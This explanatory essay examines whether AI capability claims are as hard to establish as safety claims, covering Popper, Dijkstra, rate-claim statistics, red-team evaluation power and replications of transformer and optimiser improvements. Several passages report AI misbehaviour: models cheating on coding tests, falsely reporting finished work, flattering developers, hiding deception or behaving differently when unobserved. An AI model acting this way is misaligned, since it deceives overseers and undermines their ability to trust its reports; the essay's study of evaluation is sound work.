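# Are claims about AI generalization and reliability universal claims, as safety claims are?

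## What is the dispute about?

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly distinguish capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, from safety research, which aims to keep those systems from causing harm. Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make highly capable systems act on goals their developers and users would accept. Capabilities research and safety research produce different claims. A capability claim is that a system can do something useful, such as translating a contract or fixing a faulty program, or that a method makes systems better at such work. A safety claim is that a system will not cause a certain harm, or will cause it at a rate below a stated limit.

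Several writers on AI safety argue that capability claims are much easier to check than safety claims. One success proves that a system can do a task, but no number of harmless runs proves that it will never do damage. One reply is that this argument considers only the weakest kind of capability claim, that a system can do something once. Someone buying a translation system needs it to work on new contracts, not just one it has already translated.

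### Existential and universal claims

An existential claim states that at least one thing of a certain kind exists. For example, a single black swan proves the claim "there is a black swan". A universal claim is about every thing of a kind, as in "all swans are white". A million white swans don't prove that claim, because the next swan may be black, but one black swan refutes it. Denying a universal claim always means making an existential one, so anyone who denies that all swans are white is claiming that at least one swan is not white.

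The philosopher Karl Popper built much of his account of science on the point that universal claims cannot be conclusively verified. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, nobody can show conclusively that there are no unicorns, because failing to see one here leaves open that somebody might see one elsewhere. The same is true of the claim that all swans are white. Popper observed that laws of nature rule things out. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. Many safety claims have the same form. "This model will never help anyone make a nerve agent" rules out such help for all users and all requests.

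Popper reserved the phrase "strictly universal" for claims with no limit of place or time. "Everyone in this room is under two metres tall" also covers every case of a kind, but we can settle it by measuring everyone, because the number of people in the room is finite.

His point also applies to AI. Testers who fail to get a dangerous result out of a model have not shown that the model cannot produce it, just as an empty forest does not disprove unicorns. "The model cannot do this" is a universal claim, even though its subject is a capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, report that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce statistically rigorous evidence that it cannot. By their analysis, several widely cited evaluations with reassuring results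 had too little statistical power to support the policy claims made with them.

Programmers usually meet the same idea in the form that the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave it. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, he considered a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. The number of possible multiplications was finite, but trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would therefore perform almost none of them in its working life. Its users still required every one to come out right, because they could not know in advance which few they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Instead of treating the mechanism as a black box, he proposed reasoning from its structure, which lets a designer cover all the cases at once.

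*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes the exceptions to the corollary. A tester can try every input when there are few enough. A test can also complete a proof if someone has already proved that a program that handles one member of a class of inputs correctly will handle the whole class correctly. Even then, the proof establishes only that the program meets its specification, which may be wrong.

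These exceptions offer little help with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. Such a model accepts any text, so nobody can test every input. Researchers understand only part of how it works inside, so they cannot yet reason from its structure as Dijkstra wished. No one has written a full specification of "does no harm".

### The asymmetry argument

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), completing a task in an evaluation conclusively establishes that a system has that capability. The result sets a lower bound on what the system can do, and later failures don't change it.

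Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, writes that mainstream AI researchers demonstrate the presence of something good, such as higher accuracy or more fluent text, while alignment researchers have to demonstrate the absence of something bad. That absence has to hold when hostile users push the system, when conditions differ from those of the test, and when the system itself works against its testers. A capabilities researcher might report that a model passed 99.9% of a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). Navaie argues that the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative for a safety claim, because the claim has to rule out such failures. On this view, a safety claim is a conjecture that must survive serious attempts to break it.

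Navaie distinguishes this contrast from the one between average and worst-case performance. Researchers can try to show that a hazard is absent and still report only averages.

Navaie describes what safety researchers should do, which they do not always do. In Navaie's pilot survey of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Navaie acknowledges that ten papers coded by one person are thin evidence about a whole field.

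Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on the risks of advanced AI, drew an earlier contrast based less on logic than on what tests can predict. His example of convenient research was car safety. Engineers crash test cars and drive new models on quiet roads, and the results give them a fairly good idea of what will happen in traffic. He thought most AI research was similar, since developers can test how reliably a system transcribes speech before they build it into a product. He acknowledged that some safety questions can also be tested this way, such as whether a system produces abusive language.

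Karnofsky worried about systems clever enough to recognise a test. If developers change the training and then see fewer cases of deception, they may have made the system more honest or better at hiding its deception. A system may also behave well while people can shut it down and differently once they cannot, and nobody can safely test the second situation. He added that such systems did not yet exist, so researchers had to learn what they could from weaker ones.

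The two versions of the argument are open to different objections. Navaie's contrast would hold even if every test were a representative sample of real use, because a sample still leaves cases out. Karnofsky's depends on tests not being representative, which would explain why even a very long record without failures might mean little.

### Why automated research makes the dispute matter

If people did all AI research themselves, a difference in how easily they could check the two kinds of result might only slow one field a little. But AI systems now do part of the research, and a leading proposal for aligning much more powerful systems is to have AI agents do a growing share of the alignment work. The proposal's success depends on checking that work, because people can train a system on a task when they can grade its attempts, and they can also use the grades to judge how far to trust its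 output.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that success is generally much easier to measure in capabilities research than in alignment research. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp, where experts can verify success, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work is good. Capabilities researchers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to measure whether a system will take a harmful action in real use, but they cannot safely put a suspect system where it could do serious harm. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a network's internal states, and somebody has to judge what that evidence implies.

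Bowkis and colleagues most fear a confident mistake about whether a system is safe. If ten papers each give some evidence that the next system is safe, but all rest on the same false assumption, a reader who treats them as independent will be far too sure. Repeated experiments have tended to correct errors of judgement in physics, but in alignment an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw.

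In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a race that might develop between AI capabilities and safety. Better AI systems can speed up capabilities research, which produces still better systems, and a similar loop can run for safety. Carlsmith thinks that if the capabilities loop takes off while safety work still depends on slow and scarce human researchers, the humans will probably run out of time, unless developers hold back or little safety work turns out to be needed.

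Carlsmith regards only some alignment research as hard to grade. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work, including much capabilities research, aims to improve a single number. He thinks much alignment research and some capabilities research resemble ordinary experimental science. He worries most about conceptual work, such as judging an overall safety strategy, where no experiment can settle the matter in time and people can only think and argue.

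The evidence so far comes from the part of the research that can be graded. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten known failures, with a human baseline of 28 people who each had at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the relevant failure. Public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure all the tasks. The paper's limitations section warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

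### The parity reply

All of this assumes that capability results are easier to establish than safety results. People who make the parity reply dispute this, arguing that capability claims are also universal and so carry the same burden of proof.

One version concerns methods. A researcher who proposes a new way of training models means that it will help on other tasks and on larger models, including models nobody has built, and not only on the one model and benchmark where it was tested. Claims about broad abilities are similarly general. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, treat "arithmetic" and "reasoning" as claims about a whole family of tasks, on a list that also includes safety and robustness, and they ask when a limited set of tests can support any such claim. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* contains a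 similar caution, that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context will carry over to others. Dijkstra thought people were especially prone to error about scale. He wrote that after doing a thing once and then twice, they fool themselves into believing they can do it as often as needed. His multiplier is a good example for the reply, because "this circuit multiplies" is a capability claim and the circuit's users needed it to hold for every pair of numbers.

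The other version concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking many steps on their own, such as reading files, running code or sending messages. A firm that gives an agent access to its accounts needs to trust it with next month's books, so proof that it once closed the books correctly is of little use. The firm cares about reliability, meaning how dependably the agent succeeds on repeated runs, reworded requests and changed conditions. Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks. Dijkstra pointed out that if each part of a program is correct with probability *p*, a program of *N* parts is correct with a probability of roughly *p* to the power *N*. By the same reasoning, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its own mistakes would complete a hundred-step task correctly about 37% of the time.

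Aviation shows how long such trust can take to earn. The first aeroplane to leave the ground proved the existential claim that aeroplanes can fly. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the industry needed decades to reach its current rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights.

Capabilities researchers face some of this trouble too. Carlsmith notes that models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that make up capabilities research, and that a model asked to plan how to build more advanced AI might produce a plan that fails because it flatters its developers' mistaken ideas. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for coding tasks that have no solution, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. Researchers can easily see that a score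 has gone up, but they may still be wrong about what the system did.

If capability results are as hard to establish as safety results, people can draw opposite lessons. One is that automated capabilities research may stall at about the same point as automated safety research, which would shrink the lead that Carlsmith fears capabilities research will gain. The other is that safety researchers hold themselves to a standard of proof that no engineer has ever met.

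### The tolerance answer

The tolerance answer is that users of capable systems accept some failures, so the burden of proof stays light in practice, even if useful capability claims extend beyond the cases already tried. A training method that helps on most tasks and hurts on a few is still worth having, and a programmer who reviews an assistant's code before using it can tolerate a fair number of errors. The researcher or seller therefore needs to show only that the method generally helps, or that the system succeeds in a certain share of cases. Both claims are weaker than a strict universal claim, and a single counterexample refutes neither.

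Navaie describes mainstream AI research as a field that tolerates a low rate of failure when average performance is high. Most of its researchers might call a 99.9% success rate excellent, Navaie writes, but in alignment a 0.1% risk of failure could hide an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith writes that developers can try again when a training run fails, but may get no second attempt after relying on a flawed argument that a dangerous system was safe.

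A defender of parity can object that tolerance for failure varies more by use than by field. Airline passengers accept almost no fatal failures, even though flying them somewhere is a capability, while a company that screens its chatbot for rude language as a safety measure will accept an occasional lapse. The tolerance answer therefore works only if most of what capabilities researchers have to show, including what they must show before handing their own work to AI systems, concerns uses where people forgive mistakes.

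## What do capability and safety claims assert, and what evidence would establish them?

Defenders of the tolerance answer say that capability claims are weaker than universal claims and therefore easier to establish. How much easier depends on how much weaker they are, which is often unclear in ordinary English. Someone who says "this model can translate contracts" might mean that it once translated one correctly, that it gets most of them right, or that it never gets one wrong, and each meaning requires different evidence.

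### Four forms of claim

Let X be the set of cases a claim is about, such as all the contracts a firm might want to translate, and let S(x) mean that the system succeeds on case x. In a safety claim, success means that the system does no harm in that case. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∀ means "for every". Most capability and safety claims take one of four forms.

| Form | Formula | Example about capability | Example about safety |
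|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | ∃x ∈ X: S(x), or ∃x ∈ X: not S(x) | The model has solved an olympiad problem. | Someone has found a prompt that makes the model explain how to steal a car. |
| Rate | Pr(S(x)) ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D | The system translates at least 95% of the firm's contracts without a serious error. | Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with the public contain abuse. |
| Generic | Gen x ∈ X: A(x) > B(x) | Extra training on code improves reasoning. | Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it safer. |
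| Strict universal | ∀x ∈ X: S(x) | The circuit multiplies every pair of numbers correctly. | No prompt will make the model reveal a user's password. |

In a rate claim, D is the population that the cases come from, including how often each kind of case occurs, and ε is the tolerated failure rate. A rate claim is incomplete without D. A system that translates 95% of sales contracts well may do much worse on shipping contracts, so a buyer told only that it is "95% accurate" doesn't know which figure to expect. In a generic claim, A(x) and B(x) are scores with and without the method, and Gen is the symbol linguists use for "generally", though they still disagree about its exact meaning.

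Capability and safety research both make existential and universal claims. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, need only one working jailbreak to show that the refusals can fail, so their finding is existential. "This model cannot design a pathogen" is a universal claim about capability, as is any claim of inability. The asymmetry argument is therefore about existential and universal claims, and it applies to the two fields only if capabilities researchers mostly need existential claims and safety researchers mostly need universal ones.

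### What "can do" means

The argument also assumes that one success proves a system can do a task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that people usually mean more than that by "can". They imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores the user's input and picks each word fragment of its reply at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving any answer that a chatbot gives. If one lucky success were enough, we would have to say that UNIFORM can pass the bar exam and translate Chinese, which doesn't fit how people use the word.

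Harding and Sharadin's other example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have guessed. To find out, someone would have to test him on a range of vases, and the more reliably he succeeded, the stronger the evidence would be that he has the ability. They think this is why researchers give less weight to evaluations that present single hand-picked successes.

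Failures don't settle the question either. Kevin may misjudge vases in a dark room and still have the skill. Language models also do better or worse depending on how someone words a request, and Harding and Sharadin count the wording as one of the background conditions of a test, along with any software that developers put around the model. They suggest that most practitioners work with roughly the following definition. A model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the relevant cases. With B for the conditions, this becomes:

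∃B: Pr(S(x, B)) ≥ 1 − ε, for x drawn from D

The claim that a model can do a task is existential, since it requires only that some prompt gets the model to succeed often enough. Developers can therefore try many prompts and keep the best, but one success with that prompt is not enough to establish the claim.

Harding and Sharadin think this definition is too broad. Kevin might have seen every vase in the test before and memorised the labels. Or he might be picking out the worn vases, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. In both cases he would score perfectly without being able to detect a forgery. They cite the case of BERT, a language model that scored highly on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Researchers found that three rules of thumb explained most of this success, such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with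 the premises. When the researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped.

Harding and Sharadin therefore count only the outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task, and ask whether the model reliably succeeds on those. A tester can check for a real attempt by changing the question. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that answers 57 because someone told it to answer 57 to every question fails this check.

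This definition of capability is more useful to scientists than to buyers. Suppose a model translates perfectly whenever it attempts a translation, but half the time writes a summary instead. It would count as able to translate, because the procedure discards outputs that are not attempts, but a buyer would not call it reliable.

Harmful capabilities are an exception. Harding and Sharadin note that people may worry if a model produces something like hate speech in any situation at all, so how reliable a model must be to count as capable depends on the capability. This is awkward for the asymmetry argument, because it means that a single success is stronger evidence for capabilities people fear than for others. If an evaluator gets working nerve-agent instructions out of a model even once, the developer must deal with it, but a buyer who has seen one good translation still needs much more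 evidence.

Some useful tasks, though, are so hard that one success rules out luck. UNIFORM would almost certainly never produce a working thousand-line program. A correct proof of an open mathematical conjecture also rules out memorisation, since there was no proof to memorise. Such a proof is strong evidence that the model has some ability, but not of how often it would succeed on other conjectures.

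### The look-up table

Memorisation can go further than in Kevin's case. A look-up table that held the right answer to every question in a test, and nothing else, would get full marks on the test and fail every other question. The existential claim that it has answered a hard question would be true, and so would a rate claim whose D was the test itself. Any broader claim would be false, but nobody could tell that from the test results.

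The way developers build large language models and the way the models behave outside the test show that they are not simple look-up tables. The test score supports a broad claim only together with that other evidence.

An equally contrived system could pass a safety test for dangerous knowledge by recognising each question and sending it to a harmless component, while a dangerous component handles everything else. Testers of both capability and safety therefore have to assume that a system's behaviour on the tested cases is a guide to its behaviour on others. That assumption is easier to check when the worry is memorisation, because the tester can write new questions after the developer has finished the system. New questions help less against a system that can tell when someone is testing it.

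### Generic claims

AI researchers publish many claims like "this method improves performance". These resemble "birds fly", which is true even though penguins don't fly.

People accept some generic claims that hold in few cases and reject others that hold in most, so a generic claim isn't a rate claim with ε set a little below one half. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although most mosquitoes don't, and "books are paperbacks" sounds wrong even if most books are. People seem to accept generics on few cases when the cases are dangerous, and to want more than a bare majority when they are not. "This model gives dangerous advice" might seem fair after a handful of bad answers in thousands, whereas "this model gives good advice" would probably require good answers in more than a bare majority of cases.

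No number of trials can settle a generic claim as it stands, and its defenders can call each failure an exception. To test it, researchers have to turn it into a rate claim by stating which tasks it covers, on what share of them the method should help, and by how much.

### How many trials a rate claim needs

With a rate claim, a tester can calculate how much evidence is enough. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the cases in D, and the tester draws n cases from D independently. The chance that the system gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases cleanly, so 100 clean cases are poor evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The tester needs a run so long that a system that bad would seldom survive it. If "seldom" means one time in twenty, which is the usual convention, she has to solve:

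(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. So n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

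| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| One in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, whether a failure is a mistranslated clause or a leaked password. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of completing that many trials without a failure. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

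A rate claim can also be established despite failures, but each failure increases the number of trials needed. One failure in 473 trials meets the same standard of evidence for a failure rate below 1% as no failures in 299. For a rate below 10%, one failure in 46 trials is equivalent to none in 29.

These counts assume that the trials are independent, but test questions often aren't. They tend to come in families, written from a common template or as rewordings of one another, and a model that handles one question in a family will probably handle the rest. Under the standard correction, which Kaur gives, 520 questions in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each family carry about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures then rises from about 0.6% to about 1.1%, though Kaur warns that using the corrected number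 in the formula is only an approximation.

Testers also have to say what counts as one trial. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases only about half of the responses were more harmful than the refusal. As Kaur points out, readers can estimate that the share of prompts that can produce such a response is probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. The share of responses that are this harmful is closer to what users would experience, but readers can't calculate it from the published numbers.

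All these figures also assume that the test cases come from the same population as the cases in real use. Without some link between the two, a test with no failures does not limit how often the system could fail in use.

### Showing that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this kind of reasoning to the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They choose a threshold rate p₀, run n independent trials and count the successes, k. If k is low enough, they conclude that the model's true success rate is below p₀, not that the model can never succeed. When k is zero, the test gives the trial counts in the table above.

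Statistics can help only because this replaces a universal claim with a rate claim. But the rate claim may not be the one people wanted. A model with a success rate of one in 5,000 is well below a threshold of one in 1,000, yet someone who made 5,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also work out how to use fewer trials. In a sequential test, evaluators check the tally as results come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. Evaluators who test for many capabilities at once need more trials per capability, because each test has its own chance of giving false reassurance. The simplest correction the two researchers derive, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. For ten capabilities and a threshold of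 one in 1,000, it raises the requirement from 2,995 clean trials per capability to 5,296.

Kaur is more hopeful about what existing tests can show, at least for common harms. One of Kaur's examples is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that researchers use to test whether a model will produce harmful answers. If a model produces none, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time. It is weak evidence against a rate of one in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass them all 59% of the time.

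Kaur also calculates how far such a result should change someone's mind. If they are undecided between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on 520 prompts should multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are undecided between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run should multiply the odds by only 1.3.

From such figures Kaur concludes that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, this happens once the harm rate in question is above about 0.13%. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a model with a harm rate of 1% would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even a run with one failure suggests that the true rate is lower. Kaur acknowledges that one failure in 520 counts in the model's favour at any rate above about 0.27%. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the rate in question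 is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output. A clean run on 520 prompts can't rule this out, because a model that produces the output very rarely would pass almost as often as a model that cannot produce it.

Kaur's method quantifies the tolerance answer. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. She should allow the release only if the evidence multiplies the odds of safety by at least 100. If she is worried about a harm rate of 1% and would accept half that, this takes 915 clean trials. It takes 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. If a firm is choosing a translation system, and buying a bad one would cost only twice as much as passing over a good one, the same formula requires 138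 clean trials for a 1% error rate.

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Even 100,000 independent trials on fixed prompts with no harmful result could not double the odds that a system is safe if the harm rate to be ruled out is below about one in 70,000. Kaur assumes these harm rates for the calculation because developers have published few estimates.

### Better tests and reasoning from structure

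A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence without more trials. Kaur considers an expert attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean answers to fixed prompts when the harm rate in question is 0.1%. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both kinds of model, its failure is no evidence of safety.

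The 90% and 10% are illustrations. To measure the first figure for a real campaign, evaluators would need to run the campaign on a model they know has the capability, and Kaur finds that hardly any laboratory reports the result of such a test. If an attacker sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, the messages together count as one trial.

Good attackers are valuable because of the "∃B" in the definition of "can do". Saying that a model can't do something means that it fails under every set of background conditions, and repeated trials in one set-up cover only one of them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around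 it, and it succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on all of them with several attempts. More trials in the original set-up would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

Evaluators sometimes don't need trials. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives an example it calls trivial. Anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, can conclude that it cannot process audio. Dijkstra recommended this kind of reasoning from structure.

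Evaluators can also set a task that is easier than the harm they fear. A model that can't help a trained scientist in a well-equipped laboratory will probably be no use to a terrorist in a garage. A post from the blog Planned Obsolescence points out that a model that fails such a test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Failure is therefore more informative than success here, the reverse of the usual asymmetry.

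Developers who argue that a system is incapable of causing harm have to show that it falls well short of the dangerous level, because later additions, such as better scaffolding, could make it dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) warns that this is hard to rule out even with GPT-2. The argument will also stop working as systems improve. The paper predicts that by the time AI can automate half of all cognitive tasks, it will have some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to make money and copy itself across the internet.

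### Strict universal claims

Wu and colleagues mathematically prove Dijkstra's point about testing by comparing a program that is always right with one that is wrong on a single hidden block of inputs.

Suppose that a program takes 64-bit inputs, of which there are about 18 billion billion, and that the hidden block contains a million of them. A tester who tries a billion inputs has at most about one chance in 18,000 of hitting the block. If she misses it, the faulty program and the perfect one look exactly alike. Choosing each input based on earlier results doesn't help, because every result is the same until she hits the block. The faulty program can also be simple, since it only needs to check whether the input lies between two numbers.

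The same tester can still make a strong rate claim. If she picks her billion inputs at random and sees no failures, she can be confident that the program fails on fewer than about three inputs in a billion, even if she knows nothing about how it works. Rate claims have this advantage whether the program is a calculator or a content filter.

Wu and colleagues also show how knowing a program's structure can let a few tests support a universal claim. Suppose a tester knows that a program computes a parity function, which reports whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the program computes the wrong one, 20 random inputs will expose the error in all but about one case in a million. If the program passes all 20 tests, the tester can be almost sure that it is right on every input. No comparable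 fact is known about large language models.

A rate claim about several populations at once falls between a rate claim about one population and a claim about every case. For example, a developer might want a system to work, or to be safe, in hospitals, banks and schools. Wu and colleagues show that if the settings have nothing in common, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of settings, even if the developer only wants to know the worst failure rate among them. If the settings overlap, a tester can draw cases from a mixture and use each result for several settings, and the number of trials needed then depends mainly on how much the settings overlap.

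### What this concedes to each side

Capability and safety claims about rates have the same form. "This system translates at least 95% of our contracts" and "this system abuses fewer than one customer in 1,000" are both claims that Pr(S(x)) is at least 1 − ε over some D, but with different ε and D.

Much of the case for parity therefore holds. Buyers and users want to know how often a model succeeds at a task, and one success does not establish that rate. Researchers who want to show that a model "can" do something in the ordinary sense also need evidence that it succeeds reliably, at least in some conditions. A team that announces its product works after testing it on 20 cases makes the same mistake as a team that announces a rare danger is absent after testing 520 prompts.

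The size of ε, the tolerated failure rate, gives some support to the asymmetry between capability and safety claims. At 95% confidence, establishing a success rate of at least 95% takes 59 trials without a failure, and establishing a harm rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. Few testers who can run 59 trials can run 3 million. But some capabilities, such as flying passengers, also need a tiny ε.

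The difference in D also supports the asymmetry. The cases a translation system handles depend on what its customers need, whereas a model's safeguards must also handle requests from people who are looking for cases where the safeguards fail. A failure rate of one in a million over ordinary requests is little protection against these people, because they don't make ordinary requests.

Here the two fields can differ in logical form. Someone who wants to show that a model has a capability may choose the conditions, so the claim begins with ∃B. Someone who claims that nobody can misuse the model has to cover whatever conditions an attacker can arrange, so the claim begins with ∀B. Once the conditions are fixed, the fields differ only in ε and D, but a developer who releases a model to the public can't fix all of them. Sellers of useful products can't either. They can choose the best prompt for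 a demonstration, but a claim that the product works for customers has to cover the ways customers word their requests.

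## Do methods that improve performance hold across tasks and scales?

The first version of the parity reply is that researchers who propose a new method hope it will help well beyond the cases they have tried. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, wrote that the hope is for an improvement that does at least as well as the old method on every task where people can use it. They added that researchers pick a few tasks because nobody can test them all. Several teams have re-run published improvements under equal conditions to see how far the hope is justified.

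### Re-running published improvements

Narang and colleagues studied the transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all of today's language models. Its central step, attention, calculates how much weight to give each piece of a text in interpreting the others. In the three years or so after the transformer appeared, researchers proposed many changes to it, but the most widely used models included few of them.

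To find out why, the team took a transformer with 223 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and changed one thing at a time. They kept the tasks and nearly all the training settings the same, and in most cases held either the number of parameters or the amount of arithmetic roughly constant. They trained each version first on a large body of web text and then on examples of language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each version from scratch to translate English into German.

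Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were mainly small adjustments, changes that made the model larger or slower, or changes that their inventors had developed in the codebase the team was using. The success of this last group suggests that a method's benefit can depend on details of the code around it.

The task mattered too. Transparent attention, a change that adds connections between layers, cut the language-understanding score from about 71 to 54 but slightly improved translation, so testing it only on translation would not have revealed the problem.

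To check that they had tested the methods fairly, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the team's code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat their first attempt, and none matched the ordinary transformer. They argued that a truly useful improvement should work reasonably well whatever the settings. An inventor might reply that a method that needs careful tuning is still worth having if the gain justifies the effort.

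Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, using 19 newer changes and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They scored each model on its average across 12 tests. They also trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points. The standard deviation of its score was about 0.2 percentage points, so they treated gains of less than half a point as indistinguishable from chance.

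By that standard, six changes helped, six hurt and seven made no detectable difference. But anyone who makes 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level has about a 62% chance of seeing at least one useless change pass. When Zhao and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction for this, only two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant. They then tested 12 of the 19 changes again by training models with 3 billion parameters. The table gives some of the results, as gains over the unmodified model in percentage points.

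| Change | Gain at 1.2 billion parameters | Gain at 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick, which sets small attention weights to zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm, which moves one of the steps that rescale the network's internal values | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm, which rescales the quantities that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm combined with GeGLU, a small change elsewhere in the network | +0.34 | +1.69 |
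| Sigmoid attention, which drops the rule that attention weights sum to one | −16.12 | −18.03 |

HybridNorm failed to train at the larger size in all three attempts, each time at about the same point. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of the design, which lets the variation in a network's internal values grow with each added layer. Two other changes also failed to train at that size. Of the nine that finished, the seven that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters did so again, and the other two again scored far below it. The ranking changed a good deal, though, with Softpick falling from first place to sixth.

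The paper's title is rather more pessimistic than these results. Seven changes beat the baseline at 3 billion parameters, but the gains from two of them at 1.2 billion were too small to distinguish from luck. These two may help a little, in which case the smaller test missed a real effect. Or the single baseline run at 3 billion parameters may have come out unusually low, which would make all seven look good. Only more baseline runs could distinguish these explanations. Some of the changes that failed might also work with different training settings, or in much larger models, where their inventors reported gains.

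Zhao and colleagues found that how harmful a change looks also depends on the measure. Researchers often judge a change by the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, because this takes fewer resources than running many tests. With sigmoid attention, the loss was only 2.4% worse than the baseline, but the test score fell by 16 points.

Optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's parameters after each batch of training examples, have a similar record. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, listed more than a hundred, most of which only their inventors had tested. They compared 15 popular ones on eight problems, with four tuning budgets and four schedules for changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) during training. After 53,760 training runs, no optimiser was clearly best. The ranking often changed from one problem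 to the next, and newer optimisers did not consistently beat Adam, an established favourite. Someone with a new problem could do about as well by trying several optimisers with their default settings as by carefully tuning one.

These problems were small, and the slowest took about five and a half hours on one GPU. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older and simpler optimiser, on language models. Adam's advantage was less than twofold and seemed to stay the same as the models grew. But they found it nearly impossible to train a transformer with SGD on batches of more than 128 examples, and they cite another study in which SGD, with the right settings, came close to Adam.

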